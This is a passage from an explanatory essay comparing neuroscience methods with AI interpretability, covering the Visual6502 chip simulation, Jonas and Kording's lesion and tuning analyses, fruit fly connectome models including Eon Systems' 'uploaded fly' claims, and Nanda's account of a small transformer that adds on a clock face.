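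Greg James and the brothers Barry and Brian Silverman recovered the design from the chip itself in a project called Visual6502. They dissolved the casing with sulphuric acid and photographed the surface. Then they stripped off the upper layers, photographed what was underneath, and lined up the two images. NESdev Wiki's *Visual6502wiki/Photos of MOS 6502D* dates the photography to the summer of 2009.

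James, Silverman and Silverman traced the shapes in the photographs as polygons and worked out the connections from simple rules about which shapes overlap. They presented the working simulation the following year. *Visualizing a Classic CPU in Action* (2010) reports that they made only 8 errors in tracing more than 20,000 components, and caught all 8 along the way. White and Southgate had needed some fifteen years for the worm, but its fibres tangle in three dimensions, whereas a chip has a few flat layers.

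The map lists 3,510 switching transistors and everything each one connects to. The team couldn't photograph the layer that would have revealed another 1,018 transistors, which hold wires at a high voltage by default. They inferred these from the rest of the circuit, using engineers' knowledge of how such circuits work.

Each switching transistor has three terminals, and the voltage on one controls whether current can flow between the other two. All 3,510 follow this rule without any randomness, so the map and the rule are enough for an exact simulation. Nobody had to measure signs, strengths or drifting molecules. The simulated chip runs the original Atari games.

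Researchers have a map of the chip's wiring and can simulate the chip, including the effect of any damage to it, but they still lack an explanation of how it works. An AI developer with a language model's weights starts in the same position.

Jonas and Kording treated three games as the chip's behaviours: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They simulated ten seconds of each, which produced more than 250 frames per game. A fourth game, Asteroids, didn't reliably produce a picture.

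### What they counted as understanding

Computer science students routinely learn how a microprocessor works. The processor reads an instruction from memory. A decoder converts the instruction into electrical signals that switch other parts of the chip on or off. Registers each hold one small number, and the arithmetic logic unit does sums. If the instruction is to add the numbers in two registers, the decoder connects those registers to the arithmetic logic unit and sends the result to a register. The processor then reads the next instruction.

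Each of these parts is made of smaller parts. The arithmetic logic unit contains an adder for eight-digit binary numbers, which consists mainly of eight one-digit adders. A one-digit adder takes a digit from each number and a carry from the previous column, and it produces a sum digit and a new carry, as a person does when adding on paper. Each one-digit adder is made of logic gates, such as the NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1. Two transistors in a row can do this, because they connect the output wire to ground only when both are on.

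For Jonas and Kording, understanding the chip means knowing this hierarchy, from instructions through registers and adders down to gates and transistors, and how each part's output depends on its inputs. They point out that this account mostly ignores individual transistors. An engineer can understand the adder without knowing what transistor 2,000 does.

They also mention Lazebnik's looser standard, being able to fix the system, and David Marr's three levels of analysis: what problem the system solves, what procedure it uses, and how the hardware carries out that procedure. Their own standard is a strict version of the explanation test, with the advantage that anyone can look up the right answer.

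### The Donkey Kong transistor

The lesion experiment is the best known part of the paper. Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, then started each game and checked whether the chip got as far as drawing the first frame. Disabling 1,565 of the transistors made no difference to any game, and disabling 1,560 stopped all three. Another 200 transistors stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. (These add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has, so one of the counts is probably slightly off.)

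Jonas and Kording know that these transistors carry out simple functions such as adding, and that none is a "Donkey Kong transistor". A neuroscientist who found 186 neurons that behaved the same way might well say that each one is specialised for a single behaviour.

A general-purpose part can look specialised. For example, suppose Donkey Kong's start-up code uses four instructions: load, store, add and shift (which moves a number's digits along by one place). Suppose also that Space Invaders uses load, store and add, and Pitfall uses only load and store.

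| Circuit that the lesion breaks | Donkey Kong | Space Invaders | Pitfall | Real transistors with a similar result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Load | Fails | Fails | Fails | 1,560 (all games fail) |
| Add | Fails | Fails | Starts | 200 (two games fail) |
| Shift | Fails | Starts | Starts | 186 (one game fails) |
| Subtract | Starts | Starts | Starts | 1,565 (no game fails) |

The shift circuit serves any program that uses a shift instruction, not Donkey Kong in particular. If a programmer added one shift instruction to Pitfall's start-up code, the same lesion would stop two games, even though the chip was unchanged. The result depends on which games the experimenter chose. The subtract circuit looks useless for the same reason. A part that matters only in the second minute of play would also look useless, because the experiment ended with the first frame.

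Jonas and Kording say they would have learned more from the lesions if they could have isolated one function, for example by making the chip repeat the same sum at every step. Chalfie's touch experiments on the worm came close to isolating one function, which is why the result of killing a single cell could have a clear meaning. The lesions on the chip therefore failed mostly because of the behaviours that Jonas and Kording used.

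### The other six methods

The first analysis used only the wiring. Jonas and Kording had already published an algorithm that sorts neurons into types by how they connect and how far apart they are, and had tried it on the part of the chip that contains three of the registers. The groups it produced made some sense. One contained transistors that store a value between ticks of the chip's clock, and two consisted mostly of inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. Researchers who found similar groups in a brain would probably have reported several types of cell, but the chip's switching transistors are all physically the same type. People could tell what the groups did because they already knew the circuit.

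The next method came from vision research, where neuroscientists plot a neuron's tuning curve, which shows how strongly the neuron responds to each value of something, such as the brightness or the angle of a line. Jonas and Kording counted how often each transistor switched on just before the chip drew a pixel, and plotted the count against the pixel's brightness. A small number of transistors were strongly tuned, and some clearly switched on most often at one particular brightness. None of the five transistors they show has a direct role in setting the brightness. They suspect the tuning reflects different stages of the game. For example, if the chip does more arithmetic while the screen is dark, transistors in the adder will seem tuned to dark pixels.

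They then took 64 transistors and looked at how often they switched on together during the first tenth of a second of Space Invaders. Almost every pair had little or no correlation, as if the transistors acted independently, but a model that assumed independence was badly wrong about how often many of them switched on at once.

A one-digit adder shows how both can be true. Suppose its two inputs are on or off at random and there is no carry. The sum digit is on when exactly one input is on:

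| Input 1 | Input 2 | Sum digit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Off | Off | Off |
| On | Off | On |
| Off | On | On |
| On | On | Off |

In any two columns, each of the four combinations of on and off appears once, so every pair looks unrelated. If all three were independent, they would all be on an eighth of the time, but they are never all on at once. In real neurons, neuroscientists have found weak correlations between pairs and strong ones across groups, and have hoped to learn from this how the neurons interact. The chip produces similar statistics from very simple interactions, so the statistics reveal little about what kind of interaction produced them.

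In the fourth analysis, Jonas and Kording averaged the switching over patches of the chip a little more than a millimetre across, weighting transistors near the centre most heavily, to imitate an electrode that picks up many neurons at once. The averages looked quite like recordings from a brain. Different regions had different rhythms, and the signal weakened at higher frequencies in roughly the way that some neuroscientists take as a sign that a brain is poised between order and disorder. In the chip, the rhythms are by-products of the computation. Jonas and Kording had expected a few sharp peaks and were surprised that only one kind of element produced such a rich pattern.

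They used the same regional averages for Granger causality, a statistical method for working out which region influences which. It compares two ways of predicting a signal $Y$:

$$Y_t = \sum_{k=1}^{p} a_k Y_{t-k} + e_t \qquad\qquad Y_t = \sum_{k=1}^{p} a'_k Y_{t-k} + \sum_{k=1}^{p} b_k X_{t-k} + e'_t$$

The left-hand formula predicts $Y$ from only its own past $p$ steps, with error $e$. The right-hand one adds the past of another signal, $X$, and has error $e'$. If adding $X$ makes the errors reliably smaller, $X$ "Granger-causes" $Y$. Jonas and Kording used 20 steps and a version that also accounts for the other recorded regions.

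This method has the most mixed record. It correctly indicated that the registers influence the accumulator (the register that collects results) and that the decoder influences the status bits. But it also indicated that two parts of the decoder influence each other during Donkey Kong, when they work independently, and that the accumulator doesn't influence the registers during Pitfall, when it does. A researcher who didn't already know the chip couldn't have told the true results from the false ones.

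The last method was dimensionality reduction, which summarises the activity of many units with a few underlying signals. The recording is a table $V$ with a row for each of the 3,510 transistors and a column for each moment. The method looks for two much smaller tables whose product is close to $V$:

$$V \approx WH$$

$H$ contains six signals that vary over time, and $W$ contains the amount of each signal in each transistor. Jonas and Kording chose six because that made the results easiest to interpret. They compared the six signals from Space Invaders with 25 signals that engineers know to be important in the chip. One of the six closely matched the clock, another matched the clock's opposite phase, and a third matched the signal that switches the chip between reading memory and writing to it.

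These are real features of the processor, and finding them in raw activity is an achievement. But knowing that a chip has a clock and a read–write signal is far from knowing about its instructions, registers and adders. And Jonas and Kording could label the six curves only because they had the list of 25 signals to compare them with.

### Weighing the argument

Jonas and Kording conclude that neuroscience's current methods may fail to explain a brain however much data researchers collect. They claim that neuroscientists wouldn't come to understand a microprocessor with these methods, not that neuroscientists are incapable of understanding one. They also describe the work as a check on the "naïve use" of the methods, so more skilful use might do better.

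The weakest part of the experiment is the narrow range of behaviour it tested. The simulator ran 1,000 clock cycles a second, too slow to play the games, and nobody had reconstructed the hardware that connects the joystick, so the chip only started the games up. Similarly, recording an animal only while it wakes up would reveal little about how it finds food. Jonas and Kording concede that data from start-up alone would miss much of what a processor can do.

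They could also have run better experiments. Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, an article for Stanford's neuroscience institute, points out that they never stimulated small groups of transistors directly. He suggests varying the voltages on one transistor and watching the output, then doing the same with a handful to discover the logic gates, and then with a circuit the size of an adder.

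This would probably work. A one-digit adder has three inputs, so there are eight cases to try, and the two outputs always give the number of inputs that are on, in binary. The chip's whole adder has 17 inputs (two eight-digit numbers and a carry), which makes 131,072 cases. At one clock cycle per case, the simulator would run them all in a little over two minutes.

But the researcher has to know where the adder begins and ends before feeding it inputs. Benster accepts that finding these boundaries is the harder problem in the brain, because nobody knows what its modules are or whether they form a neat hierarchy. Jonas and Kording considered writing simple programs to isolate parts of the computation, but decided against it because experimenters can't yet do the equivalent with animals. That was reasonable for a neuroscience paper, but it makes the result less informative about artificial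 networks, where researchers can supply any input and change any unit.

The methods might also work better on brains than on chips. Jonas and Kording note that neurons are slower than transistors, work in parallel on a far larger scale, and have many more inputs each, and that brains evolved rather than being designed by a small team over a few years. They say people should therefore be sceptical about generalising from processors to brains. But they argue that the chip ought to be the easier case, since it is small and fully observable, has no randomness, and contains only one kind of switch.

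Both points are fair, but a simple system can still be unsuitable for a particular method. Many parts of a processor are essential to everything it does, so a lesion tends either to crash it or to have no visible effect. Benster describes an experiment on young zebrafish in which killing neurons associated with swimming usually changed how the fish swam, and in one case made it swim more often. Lesions in a brain can therefore give graded results, which lesions in the chip rarely do, although such results may be no easier to interpret.

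The most important objection for AI is that people do reverse-engineer chips. The 6502's instruction set was widely known before James and the Silvermans opened one up, but nobody outside the original team knew which physical parts carried it out. The Visual6502 project later worked out much of this. NESdev Wiki's *Visual6502wiki/MOS 6502* lists the project's analyses of the decoder and of the timing of data moving through the chip, along with a table of all 256 instruction codes. The wiki also has a page on the chip's adders.

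Jonas and Kording agree that this kind of knowledge would have helped. They write that they could have searched for adders if they had known the processor contained them. Having some idea of the parts beforehand seems to make an otherwise hopeless task manageable.

The internal parts of an artificial network form during training without anyone planning them, so someone looking for the equivalent of an adder in a language model may not know whether it exists or what it would look like. Researchers have still explained some small artificial networks, so not having a parts list doesn't make the task impossible.

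In the experiment, a particular set of methods failed on a particular set of recordings. Seol (2026) draws a much stronger conclusion in *The Giant Hippocampus*, an essay by an independent researcher. Seol notes that the language model GPT-3 has about 175 billion weights, roughly 50 million times the number of transistors in the 6502, and argues that if the smaller system resists interpretation even when researchers know it completely, the larger one must be hopeless. The premise is false, since engineers understand the 6502 very well.

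Seol also says that AI interpretability repeats the mistake by laying correlations over networks. That criticism is fair for some work but less fair for activation patching, which he includes. In activation patching, a researcher replaces part of a network's activity with the activity from a different input and sees how the output changes. This is an intervention much like the ones Benster wanted.

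The experiment doesn't provide a base rate either. Two people applied standard methods and stopped when they had made their point, so nobody learned how long a determined team with no prior knowledge would take to understand the chip. The experiment does show that complete data and an exact simulation don't automatically produce an explanation, so AI researchers have to expect some delay even though they have none of the measurement problems that worm researchers have.

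### Running the test on artificial networks

Jonas and Kording noted in 2017 that researchers were also struggling to understand artificial neural networks. In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022), Grace Lindsay proposed testing neuroscience's methods on such networks. She argued that they suit this purpose better than a chip because they resemble brains more closely. Their units add up weighted inputs, roughly as neurons do, and networks trained to recognise objects can predict activity in the visual cortex of primates.

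Jonas and Kording chose a chip they already understood so that they could check the answers their methods gave. Lindsay prefers networks that nobody understands, because a researcher who knows the answer may steer a method towards it without noticing. Methods developed on neat examples may also be good only at finding neat answers.

When the answer isn't known, a researcher has to check a finding with another experiment. Lindsay describes four possible outcomes for a method: its results may be impossible to interpret, offer some intuition but nothing anyone can act on, suggest a definite experiment, or, at best, suggest an experiment that then confirms them.

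She imagines a network that has learned to recognise handwritten digits in images with different kinds of visual noise. A researcher applies a form of dimensionality reduction that tries to separate the activity related to the digit from the activity related to the noise. If the separation fails, the method has produced nothing useful. If it succeeds, the researcher removes the noise-related activity and runs the network again. If the network now recognises digits better, the researcher has confirmed the finding, and if it doesn't, the method has only produced a plausible story.

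The chip experiment mostly lacked the removal step. Jonas and Kording found a signal that matched the read–write signal, but they didn't alter it to see whether the chip stopped writing to memory. Lindsay's best outcome corresponds to passing the prediction test, which is easier than giving the complete hierarchy that Jonas and Kording wanted. Her standard is therefore more useful for measuring progress, though a method could meet it many times without anyone understanding the whole network.

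Lindsay proposes that researchers choose the methods and networks in advance and publish every result, including the failures. Otherwise a method could gain a good reputation from the few cases where it worked. She also accepts that some methods don't transfer. For example, most artificial networks have no rhythms, so they can't be used to test the analysis of regional oscillations that Jonas and Kording tried on the chip.

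Researchers had already run a few such tests on artificial networks. Lindsay cites several studies which found that how strongly individual units are tuned matters much less to performance than neuroscientists had tended to assume, and that strong tuning sometimes went with worse performance. These findings support the chip result in a system much closer to a brain.

Another study she cites, by Niru Maheswaranathan and others in 2019, was more encouraging. They examined recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another so that activity develops over time. One common method compares networks by looking at which inputs produce similar activity, but its results were affected by features unrelated to what the networks computed. Analyzing how the activity changed over time gave more consistent insight into the computation. Some methods evidently work better than others, and researchers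 can find out which.

More recent papers use parts of the idea. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) applies three neuroscience techniques to an artificial network that predicts activity in a mouse's visual system, but it does so to find out how closely the network resembles the mouse, not to test the techniques.

In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) went back to a system with a known answer, as Jonas and Kording had recommended. They used a simulated young zebrafish that turns and swims to follow moving stripes, and they know every connection in its circuit. They had a language model write programs to predict the activity of 36 units in the circuit, keep the better programs and revise them, over hundreds of attempts.

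The best program predicted the activity more accurately than standard forecasting methods. But it had found statistical shortcuts. It did badly on a pattern of stripes that the researchers had kept out of the training data, and its internal connections didn't match the real ones. When the researchers told the system which connections exist, but not their signs or strengths, it produced models that handled the new pattern and closely recovered the signs and strengths.

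They also tried the fish's true circuit without its visual input. It predicted the activity worse than an average of its recent values did, because real activity depends on continuous input. Anyone ranking models by accuracy alone would have rejected the correct one. Simeon's networks may have had the same problem, since they learned to predict the activity of the worm's neurons without any information about what the worm was sensing.

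The fish is an easy case, since it has only 36 units and they follow simple rules. But its results agree with Creamer's on the worm, where a model with the real wiring also did much better than one without it. Together with the chip experiment, these results suggest that a wiring diagram is most useful as a constraint on models of measured activity and explains little on its own.

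## The fruit fly: a larger wiring diagram and its simulations

Brenner passed over the fruit fly in the 1960s because its brain had too many neurons to trace. In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium, a network of fly laboratories and volunteers, published the wiring of one adult female's whole brain, which has 139,255 neurons, about 460 times as many as the worm. Fly researchers had much better tools than worm researchers had for most of the period since 1986, so the fly helps show whether the worm's delay is typical.

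### How machines did the tracing

Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, started from electron micrographs that another group had released. *The exponential distance rule-based network model predicts topology* dates those images to 2018. Software aligned the images and sorted the pixels into neurons. Such software sometimes splits a fibre or merges two neurons, so people checked the results in a shared online program. Individual laboratories first corrected the neurons they were studying, then central teams at Princeton and Cambridge did most of the rest, with help from volunteers around the world. Separate software marked the synapses.

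Dorkenwald and colleagues estimate that the checking took about 33 person-years. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is less than half an hour per neuron. If White and Southgate had each spent the full fifteen years tracing the worm, which is an overestimate, they would have spent about 200 hours per neuron. The fly figure leaves out the imaging and the years of software development, but the fly still took far less labor per neuron.

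When checkers went over 826 neurons a second time, the first version scored 99.2 per cent for agreement by volume with the second. The record of synapses is less complete. The software found about 130 million, and the team could attach the sending side of 94 per cent to a checked neuron, but the receiving side of only 45 per cent. Most receiving sites are on thin twigs that nobody had yet joined to the right neuron. The published map therefore has only 54.5 million synapses, well under half of those detected. If the losses are fairly even, a connection with 20 real synapses will show about eight, and strong connections will still look strong. An earlier map of part of another fly's brain supports this, as it largely agreed on the strong connections.

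The map leaves out gap junctions because the images aren't sharp enough to show them. It does include an estimate of whether each connection is excitatory or inhibitory. A program predicts which chemical a synapse releases from the synapse's appearance, and the researchers assume that acetylcholine excites and that GABA and glutamate inhibit. The predictions seem to be accurate overall, but any one of them could be wrong.

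### A simple model of the whole brain

In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) built a working model from an earlier version of the map, which had 127,400 neurons. Most of the neurons missing from that version were light receptors in the eyes, according to *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*.

Every neuron in the model follows the same rule. Its voltage $v$ rests at −52 millivolts. If the voltage reaches −45, the neuron fires a pulse, resets, and can't fire again for 2.2 milliseconds. Otherwise,

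$$\frac{dv}{dt} = \frac{g-(v+52)}{20}, \qquad \frac{dg}{dt} = -\frac{g}{5}$$

with time in milliseconds. The quantity $g$ is the recent input. A pulse from a neuron that makes $n$ synapses adds $0.275n$ to $g$ if that neuron is excitatory and subtracts the same amount if it is inhibitory. By these equations, one pulse through ten synapses raises a resting neuron's voltage by about 0.4 millivolts at most. Firing takes 7, so a neuron usually needs many pulses close together.

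The researchers took all of these numbers except 0.275 from earlier work on flies. They chose 0.275 so that strong activity in the sugar-sensing neurons would drive a motor neuron called MN9 to about 80 per cent of its maximum. MN9 lifts the base of the proboscis, the fly's extendable mouthpart. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis to eat.

Shiu and colleagues then switched on sensory neurons in the model and followed the activity through the brain. They could also silence any neuron and see whether MN9 still fired. They tested many of the results in real flies, using light to activate or silence the same types of cell:

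| Prediction | Result in real flies |
| --- | --- |
| Activating 11 of 106 cell types will lift the proboscis; activating the other 95 will not | 10 of the 11 lifted it, and so did 4 of the 95 |
| Six neurons are needed for the response to water | Silencing five of them weakened the response |
| Five other neurons respond to water but aren't needed | Silencing four of them made no clear difference |
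| Ir94e taste neurons, which biologists had thought attractive, suppress the response to weak sugar but not to strong sugar | Both parts were right |
| Of two groups of touch neurons in the antenna, only one strongly activates aBN1, a neuron that triggers grooming | Right, although both groups connect directly to aBN1 |

The last two are the most impressive. Nobody had known what the Ir94e neurons do to the proboscis. The two groups of antennal neurons make 103 and 78 synapses onto aBN1, so one would expect both to activate it based on the counts alone. In the model, the weaker group also excites three neurons that probably inhibit aBN1, and silencing those three lets the group activate aBN1. This may explain why the weaker group doesn't normally activate aBN1, but nobody has yet tested the explanation in a fly.

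Of the 164 predictions that the team could check, 91 per cent agreed with experiment. That figure somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because only 14 of the 106 cell types in the first row lifted the proboscis. Always guessing "no" would have been right for 87 per cent of them, compared with 95 per cent for the model. Shiu and colleagues acknowledge that most cell types in that experiment had no effect, and report 84 per cent agreement for the predictions outside it.

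They also ran a control that most worm simulations lacked, in which they randomly shuffled the connection strengths. Sugar then activated MN9 in only 1 of 100 simulations, compared with all simulations that used the real wiring.

The model's mistakes have recognisable causes. A neuron called Phantom lifts the proboscis in real flies, but not in the model. Phantom inhibits a second neuron, which inhibits a third, which activates MN9. In a fly, Phantom probably silences the second neuron, allowing the third to activate MN9. In the model, every neuron is silent until something excites it, so Phantom has nothing to silence. Another neuron, Usnea, seems to rely on neuropeptides, which the model omits.

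Shiu and colleagues list other omissions, including gap junctions, the shapes of neurons, and internal states such as hunger. They don't trust the model's absolute firing rates, only large differences between conditions. The results also depend on the guess that glutamate is inhibitory. When they treated it as excitatory, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model.

The model did much better than the Princeton group's wiring-based model of the worm, partly because the test was easier. Most of the fly predictions concern whether a neuron or muscle responds at all, whereas the worm comparison scored the size of the responses between thousands of pairs of neurons. The fly team also chose feeding and grooming because biologists already knew their sensory inputs and outputs. Both behaviors, like the worm's touch reflex, have fairly short paths from sensation to movement. The result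 is good evidence that a wiring diagram with estimated connection signs can explain circuits like these, but it doesn't test the rest of the brain.

### Adding a known task

Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron the same properties. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues let these properties vary and searched for the right values by training the network on a task.

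Their model of the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. Because the same small circuit repeats across the eye, the researchers assumed that all neurons of one type are alike. This left 734 unknown numbers: two for each type (its resting voltage and how quickly it responds) and one for each pair of connected types (the strength of a single synapse). They inferred from gene activity whether each connection excites or inhibits. Without the wiring diagram, they would have had to estimate well over a million numbers.

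They trained the network to work out how things were moving in video clips, using the same kind of automatic adjustment that sets the weights of a language model. A second, small network read the answer from the simulated neurons' activity at a single instant, so the simulated neurons had to detect the motion. The researchers used no recordings of neural activity in the training.

A cell type called T4 shows how the task helps. One subtype responds to bright edges moving upwards. It receives excitation from the centre of a small patch of the visual field and inhibition from just above. If the inhibition is slow, an upward-moving edge excites the cell before the inhibition arrives. A downward-moving edge reaches the inhibitory side first, so the delayed inhibition arrives with the excitation and cancels it. The wiring diagram shows where the two inputs come from, but not that one is slower.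 A network with this wiring needs this delay to detect motion, so training tends to produce it.

Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 copies from different starting points and compared the best ten with the results of 26 earlier studies. Together, these copies correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types prefers light getting brighter or darker. They also identified T4 and its counterpart for dark edges, T5, as cells that detect motion in a particular direction.

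Both the wiring and the task were necessary for good predictions. Copies with the real wiring but random values for the unknown numbers got the light and dark preferences right but did poorly on direction. Copies trained on the task without detailed wiring predicted the neurons' activity poorly.

Even together, they didn't always give a unique answer. For the upward-preferring T4 cells, the 50 copies fell into three groups, one preferring upward motion, one preferring downward motion and one with no preference. The correct group's average error on the task was only slightly lower than the others' (5.297, against 5.316 and 5.357). The worm models fitted to behaviour had the same difficulty, but in the fly a single measurement can show which group is correct. Keeping only the copies with the correct T4 preference also gave the correct preferences for two of the cell types that feed into T4.

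The researchers suspected that the method worked because each neuron connects to only a few others. To test this, they trained copies of artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, using the original connections but not their strengths. When the networks had 10 per cent of the possible connections, the activity of units in the copies closely matched that of the original units, with a typical correlation of 0.85. At 80 per cent the correlation fell to 0.38. When they also used rough estimates of the strengths, it stayed above 0.9 whatever the share of connections.

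The method needs a task that researchers can specify, and motion detection was a good choice because biologists have studied it for decades. Nobody could specify the task as precisely for much of the fly's central brain. The real circuit also does things besides detecting motion, which the model leaves out.

### Claims of an uploaded fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a simulated fly walking towards food, stopping to groom and then eating, beside a display of its simulated brain. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." A co-founder, Alex Wissner-Gross, called it "a copy of a biological brain", as Gizmodo reported.

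Eon Systems' own description, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. The team joined Shiu's brain model and Lappalainen's visual model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body. Every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons in the brain model. A program then reads the activity of a few neurons that normally carry commands out of the brain, and converts it into instructions such as "go forward", "turn" or "groom". Separate controllers, already trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. The team chose by hand how strongly each neuron affects the body. It calls the visual activity in the video somewhat "decorative" because that activity has little influence on what the fly does.

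Simulated flies can walk without any wiring diagram. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes one that walks and flies, controlled by an artificial network trained on the movements of real flies. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that Eon could have replaced its brain model with a few rules (groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) and produced much the same video. A real fly uses about 15,000 neurons in its nerve cord to turn the brain's commands into leg movements, and Eon simulated none of them. Carboncopies, a group that works on brain emulation, similarly argues that even a random signal could look like fly behaviour once it passes through such a simulated body.

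Philip Shiu, who led the work on the original brain model, is now Eon's head of engineering. In *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, he told The Transmitter it was fair to say that Eon's simulation was "not a full blown copy of a fly", and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Gizmodo reported Eon's claim that the virtual neurons match the firing of real ones with 95 per cent accuracy. That number may come from the experiment on 106 cell types, where the model was right for 101, but that experiment measured whether the proboscis lifted, not how neurons fired.

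The brain model inside Eon's fly is the one that passed Shiu's tests, so it is better than a random network at predicting feeding and grooming, but the video adds very little evidence about it. A useful test would be to scramble the wiring and see whether the simulated fly behaves worse.

### The digital sphinx

The simulated fly with a worm's wiring was partly a reply to Eon. Bingni Brunton, Tuthill and their co-authors at the University of Washington had started on it in December 2025 and posted it about two weeks after Eon's announcement.

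They set the strengths of the connections between the worm's 302 neurons from synapse counts and the signs from transmitters, and never adjusted them. The fly's body had 148 sensors reporting the angles and movements of its legs and body. The team connected these at random to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, regardless of what each neuron normally detects. They trained only an artificial network between the worm's motor neurons and the 42 motors in the fly's legs, rewarding it for reproducing the recorded leg movements of real flies.

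The moving legs drove the worm's neurons, so the neurons' activity rose and fell in time with the steps. The trained network therefore received scrambled information about what the legs were doing, which was probably enough for it to learn the next movement. Brunton and Tuthill's team argue that a randomly connected network would have worked equally well.

Realistic movement is therefore weak evidence that a model's brain is accurate when a trained network connects the brain to the body. The team also concludes that accurate models of a brain and a body don't produce an accurate model of the animal if the connection between them is wrong. This applies only partly to Eon's fly, because Eon chose the connections by hand and relied on controllers that could already make the body walk.

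The reviewers of Tuthill's paper agreed with its warning about missing controls but found the experiment weak. One made the fair objection that the team had only asserted that the wiring made no difference, because it had never run the random network or a shuffled version of the worm's wiring.

Another reviewer doubted that the model was meaningless, because crawling and walking are both rhythmic and the worm's wiring might contribute a real rhythm that the trained network converts into steps. Navigating by sight might be much harder to produce with a worm's wiring. The reviewer also asked how the team could have recognised a bad model that they hadn't deliberately built to be bad, such as one that used a fly's brain with its senses connected correctly.

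A good first test would be to shuffle the wiring, as Shiu and Creamer did with their models. If the sphinx walked just as well afterwards, its walking would not depend on the worm's wiring. Predicting the effects of damage would be a stricter test.

### The fly's timetable

In both the fly and the worm, researchers explained a few short circuits almost as soon as they had the wiring. Shiu's model appeared on the same day as the fly's finished wiring diagram, with predictions that the team had already tested. Chalfie's group published its account of the worm's touch circuit a year before the worm's diagram came out. Fly researchers benefited from decades of genetic work, which let them switch on one chosen cell type at a time.

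No simulation yet reproduces most of either animal's behaviour. The fly's wiring diagram is too new to show whether the worm's forty-year wait is unusual. Preserving Hope reports that many fly neuroscientists had thought a true upload was probably decades away, and expects that finding out how each type of neuron responds to its inputs will take years of work with electrodes and microscopes. The worm has 118 classes of neuron, whereas the fly's brain has more than 8,400 types. Machines have made the wiring far cheaper to trace, but nothing in the fly work so far has cut the cost of measuring neurons' responses by a similar factor.

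## Artificial networks that have been reverse-engineered, in whole or in part

Fly and worm researchers still have to measure how each neuron responds. AI researchers start with a map of the network and a simulation of it, so they spend their time predicting and explaining what it does.

### A small network that adds on a clock face

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, gave the most complete explanation so far of a trained network. They trained a small transformer to do modular addition, in which sums wrap around like the hours on a clock, where eight hours after seven o'clock is three o'clock. The network's sums wrapped around at 113 instead of 12. Given two numbers from 0 to 112, it had to give the right answer the highest score of the 113 possible answers. The network had one layer and, going by its dimensions, about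 226,000 weights.

The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of these right but failed on the rest, so it had only memorised them. After around 10,000 passes through the same data, it suddenly became almost perfect on the other sums too. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. Nanda wanted to know what the network was doing after the jump.

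He found that it places each number on a circle, like the hours on a clock face, and stores the position as a cosine and a sine. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and going past a full turn takes care of the wrapping around. If $w$ is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the network uses two school identities:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

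On an ordinary clock $w$ is 30°. To add 8 and 7, start with their angles, 240° and 210°:

$$\cos: (-0.5)(-0.87) - (-0.87)(-0.5) = 0$$
$$\sin: (-0.87)(-0.87) + (-0.5)(-0.5) \approx 1$$

A cosine of 0 and a sine of 1 mean an angle of 90°, or three steps of 30°, so the answer is 3.

The network then scores each possible answer $c$ with $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is 1 for the right answer and less for all the others. The trouble is that the wrong answers next to the right one do nearly as well. They score 0.87 on a 12-hour clock and more than 0.99 on a 113-hour one. The network gets round this by doing the same calculation with several step sizes and adding the scores. Here is the effect of adding a second step size, 150°, to the sum of 8 and 7:

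| Possible answer | Score with 30° steps | Score with 150° steps | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 or 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 or 11 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 8 or 10 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The best wrong answer now scores a full point below the right one, instead of 0.13 below. The trained network used five step sizes, which the paper calls key frequencies.

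Multiplying the cosines is the awkward part, because the units mostly just add things up and replace negative totals with zero. Nanda and Lieberum (2022), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, an earlier write-up, point out that this clipping produces a product as a side effect:

$$\max(0,\; 0.5 + \cos wa + \cos wb) \approx 0.71 + 0.70\cos wa + 0.70\cos wb + 0.43\cos wa \cos wb$$

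Only the last term is useful, and the network combines many such units so that the other terms cancel. It also does some of the multiplying in its attention step, where a transformer moves information from one position in its input to another.

### Testing the explanation

Nanda and colleagues found that 433 of the 512 neurons in the network's main processing step each closely followed a simple formula with a single step size. To test their explanation of the network in terms of cosines, they replaced all 433 neurons with the formulas. This raised the network's error by only 3 per cent and didn't change its accuracy.

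The researchers also lesioned the network. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from its output made it perform much worse. Removing everything else cut the error by 70 per cent, because the rest was mostly noise. These lesions were much easier to interpret than the ones on the 6502 chip, because the network has only one behaviour and the researchers removed parts of the proposed algorithm rather than physical parts that might do several jobs.

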